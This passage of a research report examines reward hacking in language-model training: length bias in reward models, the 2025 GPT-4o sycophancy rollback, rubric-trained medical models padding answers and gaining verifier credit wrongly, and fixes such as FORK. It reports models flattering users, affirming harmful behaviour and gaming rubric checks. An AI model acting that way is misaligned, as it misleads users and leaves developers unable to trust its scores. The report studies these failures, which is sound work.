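Lu and colleagues also added an extra signal to the Bradley-Terry training of a reward model. They built a decoder to reconstruct an internal representation of the prompt from the answer alone, and used its error as the signal. The error is small when the answer contains enough information about the prompt's request, and praise or padding should do little to reduce it. According to their derivation, the resulting score equals the ordinary score minus a constant times this error.

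| Reward model | Short version beats long version | On-topic beats off-topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| With the prompt decoder | 48.0% | 64.2% |

The preference for length almost disappeared, and the new model detected the drift more often but still missed it in over a third of cases. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, though it fell slightly on the benchmark's ordinary chat and safety prompts.

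The effect on the answers a user would see was small. Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and used each reward model to choose one. The average length of the chosen answers fell from 1,667 to 1,611 characters. Their win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 40.99%, and their length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

The rewriting test is stronger evidence than the Arena regression because the facts are supposed to be identical in both versions. It still depends on the rewriting, since a longer version might explain the same facts more clearly, and some readers would be right to prefer it. The results in the table also cover only the helpfulness prompts, which came from a sample of 100 preference pairs. Even so, preferring the longer version in three out of four cases is hard to justify when the added text contains no new facts.

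### A failure without extra length

People often suspect length when a reward model fails, partly because length is easy to measure. Gui and colleagues found a failure in mathematics that length does not explain. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 problems and scored them with four reward models. One of these, Tulu-3 8B, failed when it received the answers without the questions. Correctness was highest when the team picked the top-scoring answer out of four, and 6 percentage points lower when they picked it out of all 256.

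In that condition, the top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than the average answer. They were also about 3% shorter than the rest and had fewer equations, though these figures combine right and wrong answers. When Tulu also received the questions, its top 1% were correct about 5 points more often than average and were again slightly shorter, by about 2%. High-scoring answers were slightly shorter whether the reward model worked or failed, so a simple preference for verbosity can't explain the failure.

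The missing question alone doesn't explain the failure either. When Gui and colleagues replaced each question with the words "Question omitted" and kept the usual chat format, the top 1% were again correct more often than average. In the condition that failed, they had presented the answer as if it were the user's message, and this unusual format may have caused at least part of the problem.

In programming, by contrast, the wrong programs placed in the top eighth by the six reward models that failed on this task were about 13% longer than the other wrong programs and had about three more lines. They were more likely to run without a syntax error and to come with an explanation outside the code, but 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or built-in checks. They seem to have looked more finished. Gui and colleagues present these as correlations, and longer programs might share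 some other property that raised the score.

They also tested a scorer that simply favours longer answers. On all five tasks, including mathematics and programming, the eighth of answers it scored highest were correct less often than average. The learned reward models had this problem only on programming, so their scores depended on more than length, although the 2023 WebGPT experiment might suggest otherwise.

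### Was correctness at its ceiling?

None of these studies shows that style came to drive the scores because correctness could improve no further. Singhal and colleagues didn't track correctness during training, and their standard WebGPT reward model agreed with annotators on only 61.5% of pairs. A reward model that weak could favour length however correct the answers were. It is more likely that length was easy to learn than that the answers had no errors left to fix.

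Hard prompts in the Arena allow a rough test of the saturation explanation. Saturation should be less of a problem on them, so if it were the main reason style matters, controlling for style should change the ranking less there than overall. With style controlled, GPT-4o mini fell seven places on hard prompts and five overall, while Grok-2 mini fell eight on hard prompts and twelve overall. These results don't clearly support saturation, but they are weak evidence, because ranks are a poor measure of effect size and LMSYS did not report separate coefficients for hard prompts.

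The rewriting test compares answers that are equally correct, as the saturation argument requires. However, two answers with the same factual error are also equally correct. The preference for longer versions therefore shows how a reward model scores answers when correctness is equal, which can happen when both are far from fully correct.

Reward hacking can also begin well before correctness reaches its ceiling. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and chose the answer with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512. They then subtracted from each reward a penalty for unusual answers, computed with a second network. Accuracy now peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512, so the first peak was not the highest accuracy that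 selection could achieve. These figures don't show whether style caused the decline.

The closest thing to evidence of saturation concerns relevance. Lu and colleagues' prompt decoder ranked an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It ranked the answer annotators preferred above the one they rejected only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Perhaps both answers in most pairs were already fully on topic, and annotators chose on other grounds. Or the decoder may be too coarse to detect the differences in relevance that mattered to them.

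## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, because an answer that agrees with the user may be right. Users had liked the update in trials, so the incident is useful for testing the argument about saturation.

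### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

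Some replies went well beyond compliments. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The April update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that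 the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

### The tests before release

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions and released the update.

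No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although the company's rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. If the model had learned to earn more thumbs-up by agreeing with people, this would have counted as an improvement in the test.

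### Why agreement earns approval

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that personal questions lack a ground truth, so neither users nor developers can easily tell from a single reply whether the model is being sycophantic. Someone who asks about the maximum dose of paracetamol can check the answer on the packet, but there is nothing similar to consult when they ask whether they were right to shout at their sister.

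Suppose a user asks yes-or-no questions, is right about 70% of them before she asks, and clicks thumbs-up whenever the answer agrees with her. A model that is always right agrees with her 70% of the time, so it gets 70% approval. A model that always agrees with her gets 100% approval but is right only 70% of the time. Real users sometimes change their minds and reward a good correction, but the incentive to agree remains as long as they reward corrections less often than agreement.

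In the *Science* version of their study, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how people respond. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one case in which a person had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

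They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the quality of the affirming replies about 9 to 15% higher, and their stated willingness to return for similar questions was 13% higher. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt they were, so the effect seems to have come from the agreement itself.

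These experiments compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of the user, so they don't show whether people like agreement or just dislike criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. In one of its studies, 500 people talked briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In another study, with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

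Some of that approval may reflect a real quality. Feeling understood is part of what a person in distress wants, and an answer can provide it without endorsing a mistake. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked feeling understood or liked having a mistake endorsed.

### More flattery than usual earns nothing extra

Current models already agree with people a good deal, and making them agree more doesn't seem to please users more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model. It ran either unmodified or with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the unmodified model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher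 than the unmodified model.

The instructions changed the model's warmth as well as its agreement, so the objective version may have scored lower because of its manner. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy on separate tasks, so their participants never chose between a pleasant wrong answer and an unwelcome correct one.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants slightly disliked extra flattery. The 1,500 participants made decisions on topics such as investments and charitable giving, sometimes after a chat with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. When the researchers told the models to boost people's confidence in their initial leaning, usefulness ratings fell by 0.07 points out of 5 and enjoyment ratings by 0.03. The researchers suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best.

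If so, agreement, like verbosity, would have a best level for each reader, and a policy that went past that level would start to lose approval. But a reward model trained on approval could still keep rewarding more agreement, since its training data may not include answers that flattering.

### How much harm it does

In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, people who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than people who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of the letters in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the affirming condition.

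Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with other people.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot could help people. Their unmodified chatbots offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and reduced errors on questions with a correct answer. With the extra flattery, choices ended up about as far apart as with no chat. Evidently, a moderately sycophantic adviser can still tell people something they hadn't considered. The difference from Cheng and colleagues'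 results is understandable because Conlon and Schwardmann compared the chatbot with no advice, and few people feel as defensive about a portfolio as about a quarrel.

### Did the ceiling matter?

OpenAI attributed the flattery to a new signal that had changed the balance between qualities, so the premise of fixed weights doesn't hold for this update. OpenAI never claimed that correctness had saturated. Its offline tests "generally looked good", but that doesn't mean the model had nothing left to learn.

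Reweighting can produce flattery even when the primary signal hasn't reached a ceiling. Suppose an honest correction scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while an agreeable evasion scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest correction scores higher if only the primary signal counts. If the score also includes approval with weight w, the evasion scores higher when 0.7 + 0.9w is greater than 1.0 + 0.4w, which happens when w exceeds 0.6. Subtracting 0.5 from both primary scores leaves the model far more room to improve but doesn't change that threshold.

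More room to improve can even make flattery more attractive. If a user is right 70% of the time and a model 80%, with unrelated errors, they agree on 62% of yes-or-no questions. If she approves only the answers she agrees with, perfecting the model's answers would raise its approval to 70%, while always agreeing with her would raise it to 100%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and calculate how training with a KL penalty changes the share of answers that endorse it. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the price of moving away from the starting model, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, the new share is

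p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × c],

where a is the average of e^(r/β) among the agreeing answers and c is the same average among the others. Sycophancy grows whenever a is greater than c, whether or not correctness has reached a limit.

With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, a 20% starting share of agreeing responses grows to 40%, while a 1% share grows only to 2.7%. Moderate training therefore has little to amplify in a model that almost never endorses a false belief, whatever the user thinks. Correctness near its ceiling protects the model here, provided it holds up when users disagree, which is nearly the reverse of the saturation argument.

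In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, giving this reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. In a live test, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Both scored lower than the 0 version on helpfulness and safety, and the larger weight reduced helpfulness more. The tone became "more positive and bubbly", and too much optimisation led to repetitive sign-offs that sent the user love.

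All three versions started with the same room to improve, so saturation can't explain the differences between them. The experiment measured cheerfulness more than agreement with false beliefs, but it shows how a signal from users can change a model's manner while making other qualities worse.

### Separating the two explanations

OpenAI could test the explanations by training two copies of the model from before the update, one on the old reward signals and one on the new ones. During training, it would ask both copies questions that have known answers and in which the user states a wrong belief. It would also need to separate the topics the starting model already got fully right from those where it still made mistakes.

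| What to look at | If saturation was the cause | If the new weights were the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on the old signals | Becomes sycophantic once correctness levels off | Stays about as it was |
| Copy trained on the new signals | Also changes mainly after correctness levels off | Becomes sycophantic early in training |
| Topics with room to improve | Little extra sycophancy | Just as much, or more |

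The result could be mixed. If sycophancy grew only when the new signals were used, and only on topics without room to improve, then the weights would have rewarded agreement and saturation would have left the model little else to learn.

Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test, and its posts include neither the weights nor any record of correctness during training. Its disclosures favour the new weights as the cause, because the previous version was more balanced and the problem appeared with a single update instead of growing slowly as correctness levelled off. The evidence is limited because OpenAI changed several things at once and was assessing its own mistake within days.

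A model can also be sycophantic while its answers still have plenty of room for improvement. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions answered only 54% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, its final accuracy was 60% after a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. With instructions to be objective, its accuracy under the same pressure was 82%, while its MMLU-Pro score barely changed. So without those instructions, the model changed many correct answers that it could have kept.

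### Release tests and later measurements

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers' impressions, let some users try certain models early, and base training more on long-term satisfaction.

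Later measurements by outside researchers don't suggest the problem has gone away. Naveed and Fain found that unmodified GPT-5.4-mini sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time on three sets of two-option questions, where a neutral model would average 50%. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, the model's feedback was more positive than its neutral feedback in 95% of non-tied comparisons.

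Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and all of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Sycophancy had risen slightly among models released since 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. Neither study compares these models with the version that OpenAI withdrew, so the figures can't show how much the new release tests have helped.

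## Medical and science answers trained on checklists

Unlike a thumbs-up, a rubric states the reasons for a score in advance. In rubric-based training, a person or, more usually, another language model writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. A verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met, from 0 to 1. If the rubric covers everything that matters, a higher reward should mean a better answer.

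### How a checklist becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model in this way on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote the criteria from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 per question. The reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

One of their rubrics grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 mEq (milliequivalents) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is risky. The table scores two invented answers using the weights from their training. The long answer explains everything except how much to give, while the short one gives the dose and the reason for it but leaves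 out most of the working.

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's own values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
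| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 | 3.6 / 5.3 = 0.68 |

The long answer scores higher, although only the short one answers the question. The long answer loses 1.0 for omitting the dose but gains 1.7 from three less important criteria.

The method still has clear advantages over asking a judge for one overall mark. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, Gunjal and colleagues' best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on a mark out of ten.

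### Two verifiers and a panel

A rising rubric reward can mislead a developer if the verifier credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet or if the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) presents an experiment designed to tell these two problems apart.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, was trained on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection generated by language models. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training made it more likely to produce the ones that scored above the average of the 16.

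Each subject had one training run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers but did not supply the reward. On medical answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%. On science answers, the figures were 75.8% and 92.1%.

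If the training verifier and the panel disagree while using the same rubric, the verifier is probably wrong. If the panel's models rate one answer higher with the rubric and another higher without it, the rubric is probably flawed.

### Two signals for when to stop

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's reward improved much less. In the medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. The HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and ended at 0.277. The training reward did not show these declines, since it was highest at or near the last checkpoint.

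Mahmoud and colleagues propose two measures that would have given a warning. The *exploitation rate* looks at criteria for which the verifier has just started to give credit, comparing checkpoints 25 training steps apart:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits.

For example, if the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate rose similarly under the weak verifier for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

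The rate could also rise simply because real progress slows. Answers vary between checkpoints, so an unreliable verifier will always give some new credits by accident, and these make up a larger share when there are fewer real improvements. But accidents alone wouldn't explain why the verifier's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. The policy must have been producing more of what the verifier wrongly accepted. The verifier typically erred by accepting half of a two-part criterion, inferring a statement that the answer never made, or accepting any text on roughly the right topic.

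Calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive. The *self-internalization gap* needs no outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the policy's own instructions and sampled ten answers per prompt. They then measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric.

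Suppose the average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric in the prompt and −0.9 with it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's responses without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak verifiers, the gap stalled or reversed partway through, so a developer could have stopped training at that point. With the strong verifiers, it kept closing until the end.

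### Better rubric scores, worse answers

By both measures, the run with the strong medical verifier seemed to be going well. Mahmoud and colleagues then compared its final answers to 500 prompts with those of the base model, the same model before rubric training. The panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. Leaving out ties, there were 304 of 432 prompts on which the judges preferred the trained model when using the rubric and the base model when judging without it.

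The judges without the rubric also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges agreed on the direction of the main changes. A better verifier reduced the decline. According to GPT-5.4, the overall decline in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it was 1.65 and 0.31.

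The fall in factual correctness seems to be due in large part to longer answers. The judges' instructions tied the score to the *number* of errors, with a 7 for none, a 5 for one or two, and a 1 for five or more. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes even if each claim is as reliable as before. When the policy met more of the criteria that ask for content, its answers to the same prompt tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient who reads the whole answer still encounters more false claims.

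The same trained model's overall rating fell less on HealthBench prompts, by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the judges rated the answers without a rubric. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.8.

### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what they ask a judge to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for the absence of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The first kind is easier to write because an author can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

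| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| of which specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| of which safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The extra presence criteria added about 13.4 percentage points to the total. If the trained model had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points, a third of that gain, so rambling could lower the score only slightly. Meeting more criteria also doesn't necessarily make answers better. The model met more than twice as many disclaimer criteria as before, yet the judges rated its answers slightly less safe.

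A quality may get worse during training even if the rubric scores it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), Xia, Xu and Shi split rubrics into sub-dimensions and found that scores on some sub-dimensions systematically fell while the total rose. They attribute this partly to uneven numbers of criteria, because the policy favours the dimensions that many criteria cover.

Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between presence criteria, longer answers and false claims as a correlation, and they didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria. Their judges are language models, though on a separate set of answers the models' grades matched those of medical and science experts about as well as the experts' grades matched one another. They trained each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

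### Does the result hold up?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses some of these limits by testing other models (Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) with three training runs per method. It measures *appropriateness* with physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. For Qwen3-4B, rubric coverage on HealthBench rose from 26.6% to 32.1%, while appropriateness fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. In a separate set of runs, more than half of the drop in appropriateness occurred in the first 50 of 300 training steps.

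The trained model wrote about 10,900 characters in response to a single message, "My baby has a fever". The response failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is not to bury the referral in verbose text.

Researchers in the same study tested the incentive more directly by editing the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases before any training and measuring the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it. A policy therefore earns a higher reward if it replaces the advice with a medical term.

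Length alone doesn't explain the decline. When the researchers halved the maximum answer length, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness only reached 27.1%. The criteria themselves don't fully explain it either, since giving credit for them only in groups, where every criterion in a group had to be met, recovered about a third of the loss. So Mahmoud and colleagues' account, in which the rubric leaves out important failures, is probably incomplete, because how the criteria are combined into a score also matters.

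The medical finding looks solid. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 65.7% of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 93.6%. In science the same judges disagreed almost completely, preferring the untrained model's answers in 1.2% and 90.3% of comparisons respectively. Both tended to prefer the trained model in dialogue and almost always did in writing, so these results don't show that rubric training generally makes answers worse.

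### Adding precision to the reward

Rubric coverage resembles what search engineers call *recall*, the share of the wanted material that is retrieved. It doesn't measure *precision*, the share of the retrieved material that is wanted. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) added precision to the reward in *Eat Your Precision* and called the result FORK.

Ryu and colleagues first looked at how coverage and precision changed under the standard reward, again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and RubricHub's medical prompts. Coverage rose quickly and then levelled off, while precision and the win rate against the base model kept falling. They describe coverage as saturated, but its final value was only 35.7%, which this report would call a plateau far below the ceiling.

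In one sample answer, about whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model signed off with "Stay well!" and then started another full answer, several times over. In another, it correctly calculated the work done by a force as 2π, then added a "verification" that wrongly called the force field conservative. A conservative field would have made the work zero, but the model kept its first result.

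FORK divides an answer into *units* of about a sentence each and uses a language model to judge whether each unit is necessary and factually correct. With P for precision and R for coverage,

P = units that are both necessary and correct / all units

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

The reward is F_β, a weighted harmonic mean of P and R, so a very low value of either keeps the reward low even when the other is high. A β above 1 gives more weight to coverage.

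Each criterion that the answer meets is worth one credit, split equally among the units that help meet it. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader chooses for that answer.

The paracetamol answers can be scored with invented weights of 5 for the right dose, 3 for the warning about cold remedies and 2 for the advice on who should ask a pharmacist. The bare answer has one unit and the cautioned answer has three. Suppose the padded answer has eight: the same three, four about brand names and a repetition of the dose. (FORK discards greetings and similar text, so this count omits the praise.) The two dose units get half a credit each, the warning and the pharmacist advice get a full credit each, and the brand names get nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, four of the eight units are necessary, and all of them are correct.

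| Answer | R | P | F with β = 1 | F with β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Cautioned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The standard reward would give the cautioned and padded answers the same score, 1. With FORK, padding reduces the reward by a third when β is 1. But the result is sensitive to the threshold. At 0.6, neither sentence about the dose would count as necessary, so the padded answer's F with β = 1 would drop to 0.4.

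### What precision changed

Ryu and colleagues trained the model with FORK and with several other rewards, then used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers to medical test prompts:

| Reward in training | Coverage | Precision | Win rate against base | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
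| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK raised the win rate to 68.0%, from 10.6% for OnlineRubrics, the best of the coverage rewards. OnlineRubrics adds new criteria during training by comparing the policy's answers with the base model's. FORK's answers were also 2.6 times shorter than those from the standard reward, but their coverage was about three points lower. With β = 1.25, coverage matched the standard reward's 35.8%.

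Ryu and colleagues tried the simplest remedy for an unbalanced rubric, raising the weights of the absence criteria, but the win rate reached only 8.5%. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, that the whole answer be necessary and that it be factually correct, gave a win rate of 4.3%. This is probably because one yes-or-no verdict on a 9,000-character answer gives no credit for removing one useless sentence out of fifty, whereas FORK's precision improves with every useless sentence the policy removes. If all 16 answers to a prompt fail the criterion, it also has no effect on which of them training favours.

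The size of FORK's advantage depends a good deal on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, which emphasize conciseness and special attention to factual errors, and these are close to the qualities that FORK rewards. Under a different set of instructions, the win rate of a FORK variant whose answers averaged 6,748 characters rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. FORK itself did well under both sets, with a win rate of 84.8% under the second. But Ryu and colleagues published no result for the standard reward under the second set, so the standard reward's 3.1% win rate under the first may be partly due to the judge's strictness about length.

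FORK is also limited by the rubric. If no criterion covers how an overdose damages the liver, a clear explanation of it earns no credit and lowers precision, just as a brand name does. The reward may therefore discourage open-ended qualities that the rubric's author didn't think of.

### Room that the reward left out

When answers got worse in these runs, it was not because the important bounded qualities had reached their ceilings. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong medical run, the model still failed more than half of the presence criteria, by weight, at the end of training. Factual correctness started at 4.85 out of 7 and fell.

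The rubric scores could have gone much higher, because the base model could produce answers that met most of the criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria into its instructions, the panel gave it 0.75, about twice the best result in the weak-verifier medical run. That score overstates the model's knowledge, because about half of the weight was for specific statements it could copy from the instructions.

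The score also rose because answers became more complete, which is a real and important part of their quality. On many medical questions, completeness is probably bounded. But the reward function rewarded little else, so the policy could give up correctness, relevance and brevity while losing little reward. This is closer to the earlier website example, where an objective that omits well-being and diversity drives them down, than to the saturation argument.

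Including an omitted quality doesn't guarantee that it improves. FORK's answers scored 4.81 for factual correctness, compared with 3.77 with the standard reward and 4.90 for the base model. FORK prevented most of the drop but didn't improve on the base model, even though the score could have risen by more than two points.

A rubric score can nevertheless reach a ceiling. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics until GPT-4o-mini, the training verifier, gave it an average reward of about 98%. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded its answers to difficult HealthBench prompts. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% late in training. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%, so harder prompts explain only part of the gap between 98% and 28.2%.

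In a second run, they randomly left about half of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one criterion always being counted. The late training reward was almost the same, at 97.6%, but the stronger judge's average was 30.1%. The two runs differed more in science, where the training rewards were 94.8% and 95.7% and the stronger judge's scores were 50.4% and 57.4%. By that stage, the training reward barely differed between the better policy and the worse one.

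## Mathematics problems marked only right or wrong

A medical rubric can leave out something important, and a judge can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. Mathematics problems with a single final answer avoid most of this trouble. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The average reward can't exceed 1, and length and flattery don't raise it by themselves.

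If developers use only this reward, the score can't rise past the ceiling, so there is no further rise to explain with the saturation argument. In practice, they often add smaller rewards for format, brevity or style. Once most answers are correct, the effect of these smaller rewards depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates.

### How GRPO compares answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

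advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

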